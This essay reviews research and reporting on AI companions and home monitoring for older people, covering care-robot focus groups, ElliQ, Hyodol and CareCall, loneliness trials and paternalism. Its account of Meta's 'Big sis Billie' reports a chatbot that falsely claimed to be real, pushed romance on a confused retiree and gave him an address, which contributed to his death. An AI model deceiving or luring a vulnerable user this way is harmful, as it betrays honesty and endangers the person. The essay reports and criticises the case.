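Information about feelings is closer to what a companion might collect. For *Older Adults' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, Cho, Cho and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in Philadelphia who had lived with seven types of sensor for six months. The sensors recorded behaviour that might be linked to loneliness, such as time at home, television viewing and sleep. One participant would have given the results to her therapist, and another thought they could help professionals identify when she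 felt lonely. A third said, "I might be a little selective about friends, family".

Others doubted that sensors could detect loneliness at all, and one called the idea a waste of money. These doubts are another reason to be selective about who receives the results. If sensors show that someone watched television all week, a therapist can ask whether they were lonely or enjoying a series, while a relative may simply start to worry.

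### Focus groups on a robot that reports falls

The fullest discussions of a machine that is both helper and monitor come from a European project to develop a home robot. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 123 participants were older people, unpaid carers and paid carers. They discussed four stories in which an older person disagreed with others about how to use the robot.

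One story was about Louis, who is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, and he doesn't want his family to rush over each time. Recently, though, he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns looking after him. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls.

On most questions, participants gave priority to the older person's choices. For example, many thought Louis's online gambling was his own business. But in every group, the predominant view was that the robot should get help after a fall even if he had told it not to. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first, and one paid carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose whom the robot alerted, but it had to alert someone.

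Under that rule, the companion of the 84-year-old woman who tripped on her rug would not tell her daughter, because the woman got up after a minute. The groups' support for overriding Louis is therefore a weaker reason to override her than it first appears. People were also more likely to favour an alert for Louis because he had just come to harm without one. If he had always got up unaided, more of them might have sided with him.

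In another story, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's encouragement to walk and tells her nurse that she is moving about more. Participants generally liked reminders to take medicine, but they disliked the idea of a robot that kept pressing her or withheld help until she obeyed. Some worried that she would become dehydrated if it refused to fetch her water. Participants thought that persuasion should be left to people, who can listen to her reasons and know when to stop.

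Focus group participants disagreed about whether the robot should reveal that Marie had not been walking. One older participant found this "very Big Brother-ish", a way to catch her out in a lie. A Dutch paid carer thought it an advantage that patients "cannot cheat" when measurements go straight to a doctor. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015), which used the same focus groups, found that the older people were the most willing to have the robot act as an extension of the healthcare team. One of them thought there was no point in having the robot otherwise.

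Participants were more wary of passing health information to relatives. A British participant thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should know about falls he couldn't get up from, but not about anything too personal. Several participants wanted his sons to make the decisions, although the daughters-in-law provided much of his care. A single "share with family" setting would not allow for these distinctions, which matter a good deal to some people.

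The participants were better informed than most of the public, since many belonged to the project's user panels and some had taken part in its earlier sessions. Draper and Sorell also wrote the stories to bring out conflicts they had already identified in a philosophical paper, so the discussions may have missed other concerns.

### Agreeing once, and losing visits

Many focus-group participants thought that someone who had agreed to have a robot should stick to the agreement, but research on telecare in use suggests that one agreement is not enough. In the EFORTT project, Mort, Roberts and colleagues observed telecare in England, Spain, the Netherlands and Norway from 2008 to 2011, interviewed people and held panels of older citizens. In *Ethical implications of home telecare for older people*, they conclude that people often wrongly treat installation as a one-off event, and that users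 and carers should keep taking part in decisions about the system. They found that some systems helped people look after themselves, while others took control away from them and made them dependent in new ways.

The older people in EFORTT also worried that services would use telecare to save money by replacing face-to-face care. Better privacy settings would not address this worry, because a woman might accept a sensor that reports she is up and about but still object if her carer stops visiting as a result. The project's final report summary, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, concludes that telecare cannot replace either health services or informal care. An AI companion could make the worry more serious, because a service might expect it to replace the conversation in a visit as well as the check on the person's wellbeing.

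### Acceptance and resignation

Most people in these studies had volunteered, and those with the strongest objections may have stayed away. In the brain-injury study, 12 of the 19 people invited gave an interview. One patient declined, and two others could not take part because of poor cognition, although families are often keenest to monitor people like them. Participants already knew the researchers who interviewed them. Some patients also had a relative with them, which may have made them reluctant to criticise sensors that the relative found reassuring.

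Berridge and Wetle avoided that last problem, but their participants had never lived with the devices, and the people in the focus groups had never lived with the robot. Experience can make people more relaxed. Most of the Philadelphia participants said they had hardly noticed the sensors, apart from some annoying lights at night. But experience can also make people more concerned. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of home monitoring in which 60% of users had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns increased after a year.

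Even sincere agreement to monitoring can be hard to interpret when the alternative is a care home. A British paid carer in the focus groups would have told Louis that alerts were "the bare minimum", without which the carers could no longer support him at home. An unpaid carer wanted users to sign an agreement to have the robot "instead of going into a care home". The carers may have been right about what they could safely manage. But someone who accepts monitoring on those terms may only dislike it less than moving. To find out, researchers could also ask whether she would still want it if she could refuse and stay at home.

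## Trials and field studies of AI companions

Controlled trials suggest that a companion device can make older people slightly less lonely or depressed over a few weeks. Researchers know much less about whether people keep using one for years, and they have no good evidence that it prevents hospital stays or deaths. Most trials tested devices only as company or mental exercise, but several devices now in use pass on part of what their users say to relatives or officials.

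### What three companions collect, and who hears about it

ElliQ, which Intuition Robotics sells in the United States to people over 60, looks like a small lamp beside a touchscreen. It starts conversations without waiting for a command, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their medicines. It costs at least $40 a month plus a $250 joining fee, according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), although some public agencies supply it free.

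ElliQ has cameras and microphones. Intuition Robotics says on its product pages that an idle ElliQ listens only for its name and records nothing, and that the cameras only detect motion except during video calls and selfies. The company's *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) is broader. It describes the cameras and microphones as monitoring the surroundings and ambient sound, and it allows the company to collect text, audio and video of users' conversations with the device. The company keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using ElliQ. If the user withdraws consent and tells customer support, the company deletes the data, except what it needs for legal reasons.

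ElliQ can tell a chosen contact, such as a daughter, that its user feels ill or is in pain. The company promises to do this only with the user's explicit consent, but under its privacy policy it may give relevant health information to a relative or other designated contact without prior authorisation. In an emergency, it may share personal information with or without notice. Users can ask in writing for tighter limits, but the company can usually refuse. The company also calls itself compliant with HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, although according to its policy HIPAA does not apply to ElliQ and the company tries to follow the law's rules anyway.

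Users can tell ElliQ to be quiet for a while or switch it off at the back. Cancelling the subscription means sending the device back, and the company charges $1,500 if it does not arrive within 45 days.

An idle ElliQ would probably not have reacted when the 84-year-old woman tripped on her rug, because it would have been waiting to hear its name. Intuition Robotics does not sell ElliQ as an emergency device and tells users to call 911. If the woman mentioned the fall the next day and asked ElliQ not to tell her daughter, the company's promise would cover her request, but the wording of its policy might not.

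Newer functions make ElliQ more of a monitor. According to The Robot Report, ElliQ can turn a chat about a trip to the market into a score for how well someone manages everyday tasks. The score can go to a long-term care provider or to Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. ElliQ can also assess fall risk through its camera and alert clinicians and family to early warning signs. These functions are hard to reconcile with *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, which describes a consumer device not intended to detect or diagnose illness.

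Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll that behaves like a small grandchild. About 14,500 are in use, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP report. Individuals own some, and local governments rent out others. The doll converses using ChatGPT and scripts that the company wrote after interviewing older people. Users agree in advance to share certain recordings, such as those about sleep, mood, meals and pain, with their welfare workers. The company keeps other voice recordings to train the chatbot. The doll's sensors also notify relatives of an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). Users can refuse at the start to share their recordings, but anyone who changes their mind later would presumably have to tell the service that supplied the doll.

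CLOVA CareCall, from the South Korean internet company Naver, needs only a phone. It calls people who live alone, talks with them and reports to local government staff. It picks up only what they say during the call, and they can end it by hanging up. Not answering is a less reliable way to refuse, because a service meant to find people in trouble can hardly ignore a missed call when the person may have collapsed.

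### Loneliness and mood

The most relevant recent trial is Murayama and Takase's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), which took place in and around Tokyo. It randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone either to four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or to no service. Two people with the robot and three without it dropped out, leaving 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, nearly all were women, and none had a significant physical or cognitive impairment.

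Loneliness scores, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The difference was 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). When planning the trial, the researchers had treated a 7-point difference as meaningful, and the whole interval is below that. Wellbeing also improved by 1.9 points more with the robot, on a 25-point scale, but there was no clear difference in depression or in contact with friends and family.

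The trial also did not test artificial intelligence. When a participant spoke to the robot, a trained human operator received her message and wrote a reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could also send messages through the robot. The comparison group had no extra contact. The trial therefore shows that lonely people may feel a little better when someone kind answers them at any hour. A language model might do as well, but these results can't establish that.

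Pooled results from earlier trials are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Symptoms of depression fell by a quarter of a standard deviation more with the technology than without it (interval 0.02 to 0.48). If scores on a 15-point depression questionnaire had a standard deviation of 3, that would be a difference of less than one point.

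Many of these participants did not use anything like an AI companion. Of the 611 people, 277 were in two trials of cognitive training, one led by a robot and one on a computer. Interventions with a cognitive focus had more consistent effects than those that offered companionship. Only one trial, of 50 Americans over 12 weeks, tested a conversational voice system that people used every day.

The pooled estimate for loneliness favoured the technology, but the interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, which is compatible with a very large benefit or serious harm. Only three of the trials had measured loneliness, and their results disagreed. The Tokyo trial was not among them. Its 3.1 points equal about 0.3 of a standard deviation under the researchers' planning assumptions, close to the pooled effect on depression.

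*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes two Korean studies with different results. The first followed 60 older people living alone for two months, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among those with the robot. The second was an analysis of data from Hyodol users, in which some groups became less lonely and depressed, but by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

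Provincial officials in South Jeolla gave 100 robot dogs to older people living alone in the city of Mokpo. They reported that depression scores fell and more people took their medicines as prescribed (Kim, 2026, *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression among elderly*). But some people may have received a robot at a low point and would have improved without one.

At least one randomised trial has tested ElliQ. The registry entry *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, from Baycrest, a Toronto centre for the care of older people, describes a plan to give ElliQ to half of the participants for eight weeks while the others waited their turn. The trial enrolled 54 people aged 70 or over, though the researchers had hoped for 100. The registry lists it as completed but gives no results.

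### New York's 95%

The best-known figure about AI companions is the 95% reduction in loneliness that New York State claims for ElliQ. The state's Office for the Aging has been giving the device to isolated older people since 2022. By early 2026 it had placed about 750 of its roughly 900 devices, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site that also repeats the 95% claim.

The 95% is the share of users who reported feeling less lonely, according to the office's director, Greg Olsen, in Fortune (2023), not the amount by which loneliness fell. Someone who feels only slightly less lonely counts fully towards that percentage. If every participant with a robot in Tokyo had improved by their group's average of 3.7 points out of 80, a survey of this kind could have produced a 100% success rate.

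The figure probably comes from a survey by ElliQ's maker, or from one very like it. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, reports that the company sent questions to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 answered. Of those, 95.9% reported less loneliness. The post calls them a "randomized group", but they all had an ElliQ, so there was no control group. "Randomized" can only mean that the company picked them at random from its users.

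The survey also left out anyone who had given up within a month. If none of the 105 people who did not answer had benefited, the share who felt less lonely would drop to about 60%. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* gives a lower figure, 80%, for a study that also had 173 users. If this is the same survey, the company may have counted weaker agreement as a success.

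Elizabeth Broadbent, a researcher who has studied ElliQ, told The Robot Report that most respondents found it a good companion, and that the next step should be a randomised trial comparing it with something else. The comparison is needed because a weekly call from a volunteer might help as much as ElliQ does, and New York's figures can't show whether it would.

### CareCall in the field

CareCall began as a way to track symptoms during the pandemic. *CareCall* (2020) describes twice-daily automated calls to people in Korea and Japan who had been in contact with COVID-19 patients. The system asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing. Over three months it produced 0.9% false positives and missed one case. These are good figures for a short list of fixed questions, but judging from an open conversation whether someone is in trouble is much harder.

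Later versions used a language model to hold such conversations with people who lived alone. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, observed focus groups and held interviews, with 34 people in all, including users, developers and staff who monitored the calls. They found that the calls eased some users' loneliness, reduced the staff's workload and gave staff a fuller picture of each person. But the groups expected different things of the service, and it did not always meet users' health needs. The study had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how the service worked than of how much it helped.

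### Whether people keep using them

Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State, has had an ElliQ for about four years. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he felt like a dummy at first, but later felt that "it's like you have somebody living with you". He still sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while.

Nobody has published good figures on how many people keep using ElliQ long term. Hoodline reports that active users in New York interact with it about 37 times a day, for 23 minutes in total. That averages 37 seconds each time, so many of these interactions must be greetings or reminders rather than conversations. The figures also leave out people who have stopped using the device. ElliQ's maker told The Robot Report that over 90% of people stayed with its wellness coaching for the first month, but a month is too short to show whether people continue after the novelty wears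 off.

In the Tokyo trial, nearly everyone kept the robot for all four weeks. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, though individuals ranged from one to 18, and 26 of the 34 who finished said they were satisfied. These results are encouraging, but everyone had volunteered and knew they would have the robot only briefly.

Unprompted speech may put some people off. Studies covered by *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots* found that people were surprised or annoyed when a robot started talking, and some thought it rude or patronising. A companion that checks on people needs to speak first, because someone who is ill may not start a conversation. But speaking first may also lead people to switch the companion off.

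### Whether anyone is safer

No controlled trial has shown that an AI companion finds emergencies sooner, keeps people out of hospital or reduces deaths. The Tokyo trial measured none of these outcomes, and it was too small and too short to show much about them. Even if a quarter of such people went into hospital each year, fewer than one person in each group would be expected to do so during the four weeks. Gou and colleagues pooled results only for depression and loneliness. The New Zealand trial of the iRobi robot for people with lung disease measured health care use, but it was also far too small.

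A safety trial would need thousands of people and at least a year, and South Korea is well placed to run one. According to the AFP report, more than 3,920 people there died alone in 2024 and lay undiscovered for some time, and officials have chosen some devices partly to detect signs of these "lonely deaths". Finding a body sooner matters to families and neighbours but does not save the person, so officials would have to count how many people the devices found alive and in need of help, and how many of them someone would have found anyway.

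The Korean government does not seem to be waiting for such evidence. *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the country faces a projected shortage of nearly a million care workers and plans to use robots and AI monitoring to provide round-the-clock care from 2028. If local governments introduced the service district by district, in random order, they could measure its effect on admissions and deaths without withholding it from anyone for long.

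### Talking to something that reports

No study seems to have tested directly whether people tell a companion less when they know it passes on what they say. The closest evidence is about memory. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) drew on 1,252 call logs from a version of CareCall that remembered earlier calls, and on interviews with nine users. Memory made the service feel familiar and led people to disclose more about their health, but it also raised privacy concerns.

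All of these people were using a service that staff monitored, so monitoring does not stop everyone from talking. It did not stop everyone in Tokyo either, where human operators received every message. Some people may even say more because they want the council to know that they are in pain. Neither study can show which subjects people avoided. For example, a woman might readily tell a welfare worker about a sore knee through her doll but never mention that she had left the gas on.

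The consequences of being reported probably matter as much as the reporting. A user who learns that a chat about shopping can produce a score for Medicaid has good reason to be careful about what she says. She might hide a difficulty for fear of losing her independence, or exaggerate one to keep her home help. Either would make the score less accurate and the conversation less comforting.

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Intuition Robotics discussed early on whether a relative who had paid for the company's ElliQ companion should have any claim on the user's data. They decided that the user should control it, and the company's code of ethics promises to share data only with "explicit and specific permission". If a relative suggests a health goal, ElliQ proposes it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees. The paper is based on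 an analysis of company documents, not users' experience, and two of its seven authors work for the company. The code also sets stricter limits than the company's privacy policy on what the company may tell relatives.

A fairly simple experiment could measure whether reporting to a nurse changes what people tell a companion. Researchers would give everyone the same companion and randomly choose whether each user's health remarks were passed to a nurse or kept private. Both groups would know their arrangement. If the private group mentioned falls, low mood or missed medicines twice as often, a reporting companion would be missing half of the problems it was meant to detect.

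### Attachment and refusal

An AFP report describes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone in the South Korean city of Yongin and has a Hyodol doll. She became severely depressed after back surgery and has little contact with her daughter. The doll greets her at the door, sings when she is bored and tells her it loves her. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," she said. Another user, who is 79, had gone whole days without speaking to anyone before her doll arrived.

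The company set out to create this attachment. Its head, Kim Ji-hee, told TaiwanPlus that the character is "a child who cannot survive without grandmother". She believes that many older Koreans, after a lifetime of providing for their families, feel empty when nobody needs them. So the doll asks its user to hold its hand or share a snack, and when she comes home it can tell her, "I waited for you all day". Jung and Kim found in a case study of the doll's emotional language that its childlike form leads people to look after it by hugging and dressing it.

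Being needed may be good for people. A nurse who recommended the doll to Bang told AFP that she had seen it ease depression significantly. But feeling needed could also make someone reluctant to shut the doll in a drawer when she wants privacy, and a greeting like that might make her feel guilty for having gone out. By contrast, ElliQ's makers have a code that limits how often the device approaches its user each day and requires it to encourage contact with other people, because they see overdependence as a risk.

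Researchers have also yet to test whether attachment makes monitoring harder to refuse, but the way companies arrange consent makes it likely. Under ElliQ's policy, anyone who disagrees with any of its terms is not to use the device. The company can make substantial changes with seven days' notice, and it treats continued use as acceptance. A new customer who dislikes a clause can buy something else, but Niemiec, after four years with the device, would have to give up something he compares to a person living with him.

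Consent given at the start may also suit a user less well over time. A Hyodol user agrees to share recordings about her mood before she has had a conversation with the doll. A year later she may be confiding in it about her divorce and may have stopped thinking about the welfare worker. She would be freer to refuse if she could turn off the reports and keep the doll unchanged. Services could learn from offering long-standing users that choice and counting how many turn the reports off.

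The nurse also worried that families might visit less if they thought the dolls were looking after their parents. According to the scoping review, people in London and Osaka who tried a companion robot were similarly concerned that it might replace human contact. If visits do fall, older people will find it even harder to refuse the companion, because they will have less human company without it.

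### When the companion is taken away

A companion can disappear because a pilot ends, a grant runs out, a subscription lapses or a company fails. ElliQ does not work without a subscription. If New York stopped paying for its users' subscriptions, they would have to pay themselves or lose the device. Many of them got it because they were isolated.

Almost nothing is known about how people cope when a companion robot is taken away. In the Tokyo trial, staff collected the robots and the final questionnaires on the same visit, so the answers recorded how people felt as they were losing the robot, not a month later. The Baycrest trial came closer, because its first group answered the same questions again after eight weeks without ElliQ. If they had ended up lonelier than before it arrived, that would suggest that a temporary companion can do harm. Even then, the trial had no comparison group that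 went without ElliQ throughout, because the other group had it during those eight weeks.

The user's data can outlast the companion. If another company buys Intuition Robotics, the data will be among the assets it acquires.

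## Case reports of an AI microphone and a chatbot

Trials of AI companions have been too small and short to detect rare disasters, and they provide little evidence about what happens when a family listens in. Two journalists have described individual cases in detail. Steven Blum wrote about monitoring his own father with a device that picks up private conversation, and Jeff Horwitz of Reuters investigated the death of a confused man who had set out to meet a chatbot.

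### Listening to a father from 5,000 miles away

In 2026, Blum published an account of his father in an Architectural Digest series produced with WIRED. The father is 86, and his home is also a shrine to his wife, who died in 2019. According to Longreads (2026), a site that recommends and excerpts long articles, the family began to worry in 2024 that he would fall. He insisted on staying in his home, and Blum supported him. "He should live however he wants," Blum told a friend, who replied that when she was old, she would like "the right to fall down".

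Blum had also found studies in which older people declined faster mentally after moving into a nursing home, and he remembered the institution where his mother had spent a month. The studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because people often move into one when they are already declining. His father wanted to stay in his own home regardless of the studies.

*How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*, an article in the business newsletter The Hustle, describes how a man named Blum installed Sensi, an AI device that listens throughout the home, to monitor his father from 5,000 miles away. The device records coughs, toilet flushes and "even snippets of private conversations". Blum sought his father's consent, and his father found the device "pretty weird" but "worth it".

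The father chose to stay at home, the son installed the microphone, and the father accepted it. The father's verdict deserves a good deal of weight because it is his home and he noticed both the oddness of the arrangement and its benefit. But the son who installed the device was also the one who made that verdict public, and the father may have been comparing Sensi with a nursing home rather than with living unmonitored. Family pressure can also affect consent.

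Longreads asks whether an 86-year-old can truly grasp what he is agreeing to, but age alone is a poor reason to doubt it. All ten mothers in Berridge and Wetle's comparison understood the basics after a short description. It is hard at any age to foresee what a microphone will pick up over several months. A man who agrees to a device that listens for falls may expect it to catch a thud or a cry for help, but not a phone call in which he complains about his son.

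People who chat with an ElliQ or a Hyodol doll are at least talking to the device, even if they forget who else may hear about it, whereas a private conversation with a visitor isn't meant for the device. The visitor may not know about the microphone either, which is an ethical problem and, in some places, a legal one.

Blum is 5,000 miles away and cannot come round, but he can phone or ask someone nearby to look in. To decide when to do that, he mostly needs to know whether his father is up and about and whether he needs help. The words of a private conversation seldom add much to this, and listening to them is the greatest intrusion on his father's privacy. An exception would be, for example, a man who tells an old friend that he fell yesterday but tells his son that all is well. The private conversation then includes something that the son would want to know and that his father has decided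 not to tell him.

The most important safeguard here is therefore a limit on what leaves the house. A listening device could report that someone may have fallen without sending anything he said. The father could also be able to switch the device off when he has company, and to review each week everything his son had received. If he still thought the device was worth having after a few weeks of this, his consent would mean much more than his agreement on the day it was installed.

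### An invitation to New York

Thongbue Wongbandue was a retired chef of 76 who lived with his wife, Linda, in Piscataway, New Jersey. His family gave Reuters the transcripts of his chats, and Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed what happened. After a stroke in 2017, Wongbandue recovered physically but never regained the concentration to cook, even at home. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his neighbourhood. Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

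Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", an AI character that presented itself as a supportive older sister. Meta, which owns Facebook, had created the character, although users had built most of the others on the service. It was a variant of a character the company had launched in 2023 with the celebrity Kendall Jenner.

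His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing mistake, and the whole conversation was only about a thousand words long. He called Billie his sister and said she should visit him. The chatbot asked whether he was hinting at something more than a "sisterly sleepover". In garbled messages, he explained that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. When he wrote that he would not die before he met her, the chatbot claimed to have feelings "beyond just sisterly love".

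Wongbandue suggested that they take things slowly and meet first. The chatbot then proposed a visit to New Jersey that weekend. He offered to go to her instead, and asked several times whether she was real. "I'm REAL," it replied. When he asked where she lived, it gave a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code, and asked if it should expect a kiss.

Wongbandue first proposed meeting and making the journey himself. The chatbot turned the conversation to romance, suggested a date, responded to his doubts with a false statement and gave him a place to go. According to Horwitz, Wongbandue never asked for romantic role play.

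Wongbandue had some warning that Billie was a machine. At the top of the chat was a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. Its picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Someone with a clear head might have worked out what this combination meant, but Wongbandue had told the chatbot that he was confused.

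### The day he left

On the morning of 25 March 2025, Linda found her husband packing to visit a friend in New York. He had not lived there for decades, and he brushed off her questions about who the friend was. She thought someone was luring him into the city to rob him.

It was a sensible guess. Another of Horwitz's articles, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that in May of that year Meta's own safety staff estimated that the company's platforms were involved in one in three successful scams in the United States. Billie's messages also included a sudden declaration of love and an invitation to a man who had just said he was confused, which would have looked like a scam if a human stranger had sent them.

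Linda put him on the phone to their daughter, Julie, who couldn't talk him out of it. She took him on an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting with neighbours who were working on their house, and finally hid his phone. By early evening his son had called the police. Linda told Reuters that the officers said they couldn't keep him at home. The officers did get him to carry an Apple AirTag, a small location tracker, in his jacket. The police department did not respond to Reuters' questions.

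He set off for the station at 8.45pm, jogging with a wheeled suitcase. His family watched the tracker travel about two miles and stop beside a university car park a little after 9.15pm. Linda was about to fetch him in her car when the location jumped to the emergency entrance of a nearby hospital. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse 15 minutes later, but he was brain dead. The family decided to withdraw life support, and he died on 28 March.

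They looked through his phone the day after the fall. They found no clue to the friend's identity in his calls and texts, but Billie's messages were at the top of his Messenger inbox. Julie had to explain to her mother that Billie was an AI.

The chatbot contributed to the fall indirectly. The man was hurrying through the dark with a suitcase because he believed that a woman was waiting for him, and he believed it at least partly because the chatbot had told him so. He could have come to harm on another walk anyway, since he had recently got lost near home and falls are common at his age.

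### What Meta changed

Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people or start romantic conversations. It said that the character was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

The behaviour was within Meta's rules. Horwitz obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet them, and it did not require their statements to be accurate. It also allowed romantic conversations with children. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages about romance with children and said it was revising the rules, but it kept those that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults.

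Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tried the characters and found that they still routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting in person and assured him that they were real. This time Billie's invitation was to a real place, a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

Meta's later changes were for teenagers and would not have protected a man of 76. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to block AI characters or turn off their children's private chats with them. In January 2026 the company paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether while it built new versions, but adults could still use them (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*).

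Within days of the Reuters report, Robert Mahari of Stanford University pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that the victim was an adult, and worried that lawmakers might concentrate too much on age limits. Confusion doesn't begin at a set age, so a rule to protect confused adults is harder to write than an age limit.

In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has posted online, lists the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey resident among the harms. According to Morristown Minute, a local news site, "delusional" here covers chatbots that present themselves as real people. The Pennsylvania Attorney General said companies should commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

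### Which safeguards would have helped Wongbandue

Julie thinks that her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. She may be right, since he asked more than once whether it was real and seems to have had doubts. An honest answer would not have reduced his privacy or required anyone to judge his mental capacity first. But he might not have understood the answer, or might have forgotten it by the next day.

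A rule against inviting users to meet, or giving them an address, does not depend on the user's understanding. Even if Wongbandue had still believed Billie was real, he would have had no address to go to. The two rules together would have been the best protection, and Meta could have applied both without monitoring anyone.

Timed reminders look less useful. Horwitz reports that a New York law requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's chat already opened with a notice, and two people could exchange a thousand typed words well before the first three-hour reminder.

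Linda already knew that her husband was leaving and that he was not well enough to go, and she, two of their children and the police still couldn't keep him at home. An alert from the chatbot about his health and plans might therefore not have stopped him, even though only the chatbot had his own account of a stroke and confusion along with his plan to travel. Linda didn't know who the friend was. If she had known that Billie was a chatbot and the address was made up, she would have had something better to show him than her own suspicion.

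An alert like that would also have revealed a husband's romantic messages to his wife, and most of the mothers in Berridge and Wetle's study did not want their families to know that kind of thing. Searching his phone, which Linda had hidden during the day, would have exposed the messages too. Such breaches of privacy may be justified in an emergency, but it would be strange for a company to let its chatbot lure people out of the house and then rely on those breaches to bring them back.

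More monitoring of the kind Blum uses would have done little for Wongbandue. A microphone in the house would have missed the invitation, because he typed his messages. It would have picked up the family's arguments about the trip, but they already knew about those. The tracker showed them where he was, but not that he had fallen. A pendant with a fall detector might have brought an ambulance sooner, if it worked outdoors and he had agreed to wear it, though it is unclear how long he waited for the ambulance.

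Blum's father and Wongbandue had nearly opposite problems. The father's device collects conversation not addressed to it, and a relative does the monitoring. Wongbandue's chats were private, and his family learned too late that the chatbot itself was the danger. Stricter limits on sharing would help the father but would not have helped Wongbandue.

### How common such cases are

One case can prove that something is possible without showing how often it happens. The Wongbandue death could also be mistaken for several cases, because the attorneys general's letter, local news and *Incident 1180* (2025) all describe it. *Incident 1180* is an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and relies on the Reuters investigation.

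Reporting is also very uneven. Wongbandue's story became public because he died and his family found the messages and chose to share them. If he had reached Manhattan, failed to find the apartment and come home embarrassed, probably nobody outside the family would have heard about it. Such journeys may be common or very rare. Incident databases also leave out lonely people who enjoyed chatting with Billie without coming to harm.

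The evidence about the chatbot's behaviour is much stronger than the evidence about injuries. Meta's rules permitted what Billie did, and the reporter got similar results from several characters months later, so the conversation with Wongbandue was not a one-off malfunction. Meta could estimate the risk from its own records by counting how often adults asked a character whether it was real, how often it falsely said yes, and how often it then gave an address.

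Blum's account has a different bias, because few families include a magazine writer, and a son who found nothing interesting in his father's recordings would have nothing to write about. The Hustle cites a figure from AARP, an American organisation for older people, that 25% of caregivers use apps, video, wearables or other systems to monitor the person they look after. That suggests monitoring by relatives is common, but the figure covers equipment much less intrusive than an always-on microphone. To find out how many people feel as Blum's father does, researchers would have to interview a random sample of people who live with such a microphone, without their children in the room, and show them what it had passed on.

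## Arguments about paternalism in elder care

Wongbandue's family tried, for his own good, to stop him from leaving, and few people would blame them. It is much harder to say when anyone may interfere with an older person who is thinking clearly. Philosophers call interfering with someone for their own good paternalism. They have mostly discussed paternalistic laws, but the main arguments also apply to a daughter, a care service or a company that makes an AI companion.

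### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, others may only warn him, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think properly.

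An AI companion can talk, so there is usually time for a warning. The 84-year-old woman who tripped on her rug is at risk of another fall but not certain to have one. If Mill's rule for seizing a man about to cross an unsafe bridge also covers reporting a fall, the companion may tell her that people who fall once often fall again, but it may not tell her daughter without her consent unless she is too dazed to think.

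Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, sets out Mill's general case against interfering with people for their own good in five steps:

1. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it has to justify it.
2. The conduct in question affects only the person who chooses it, so protecting others can't be the justification.
3. That leaves the person's own good as the only possible reason.
4. Compulsion either fails to promote that good or does more harm than good along the way.
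5. So a person's own good is never a sufficient reason for compulsion.

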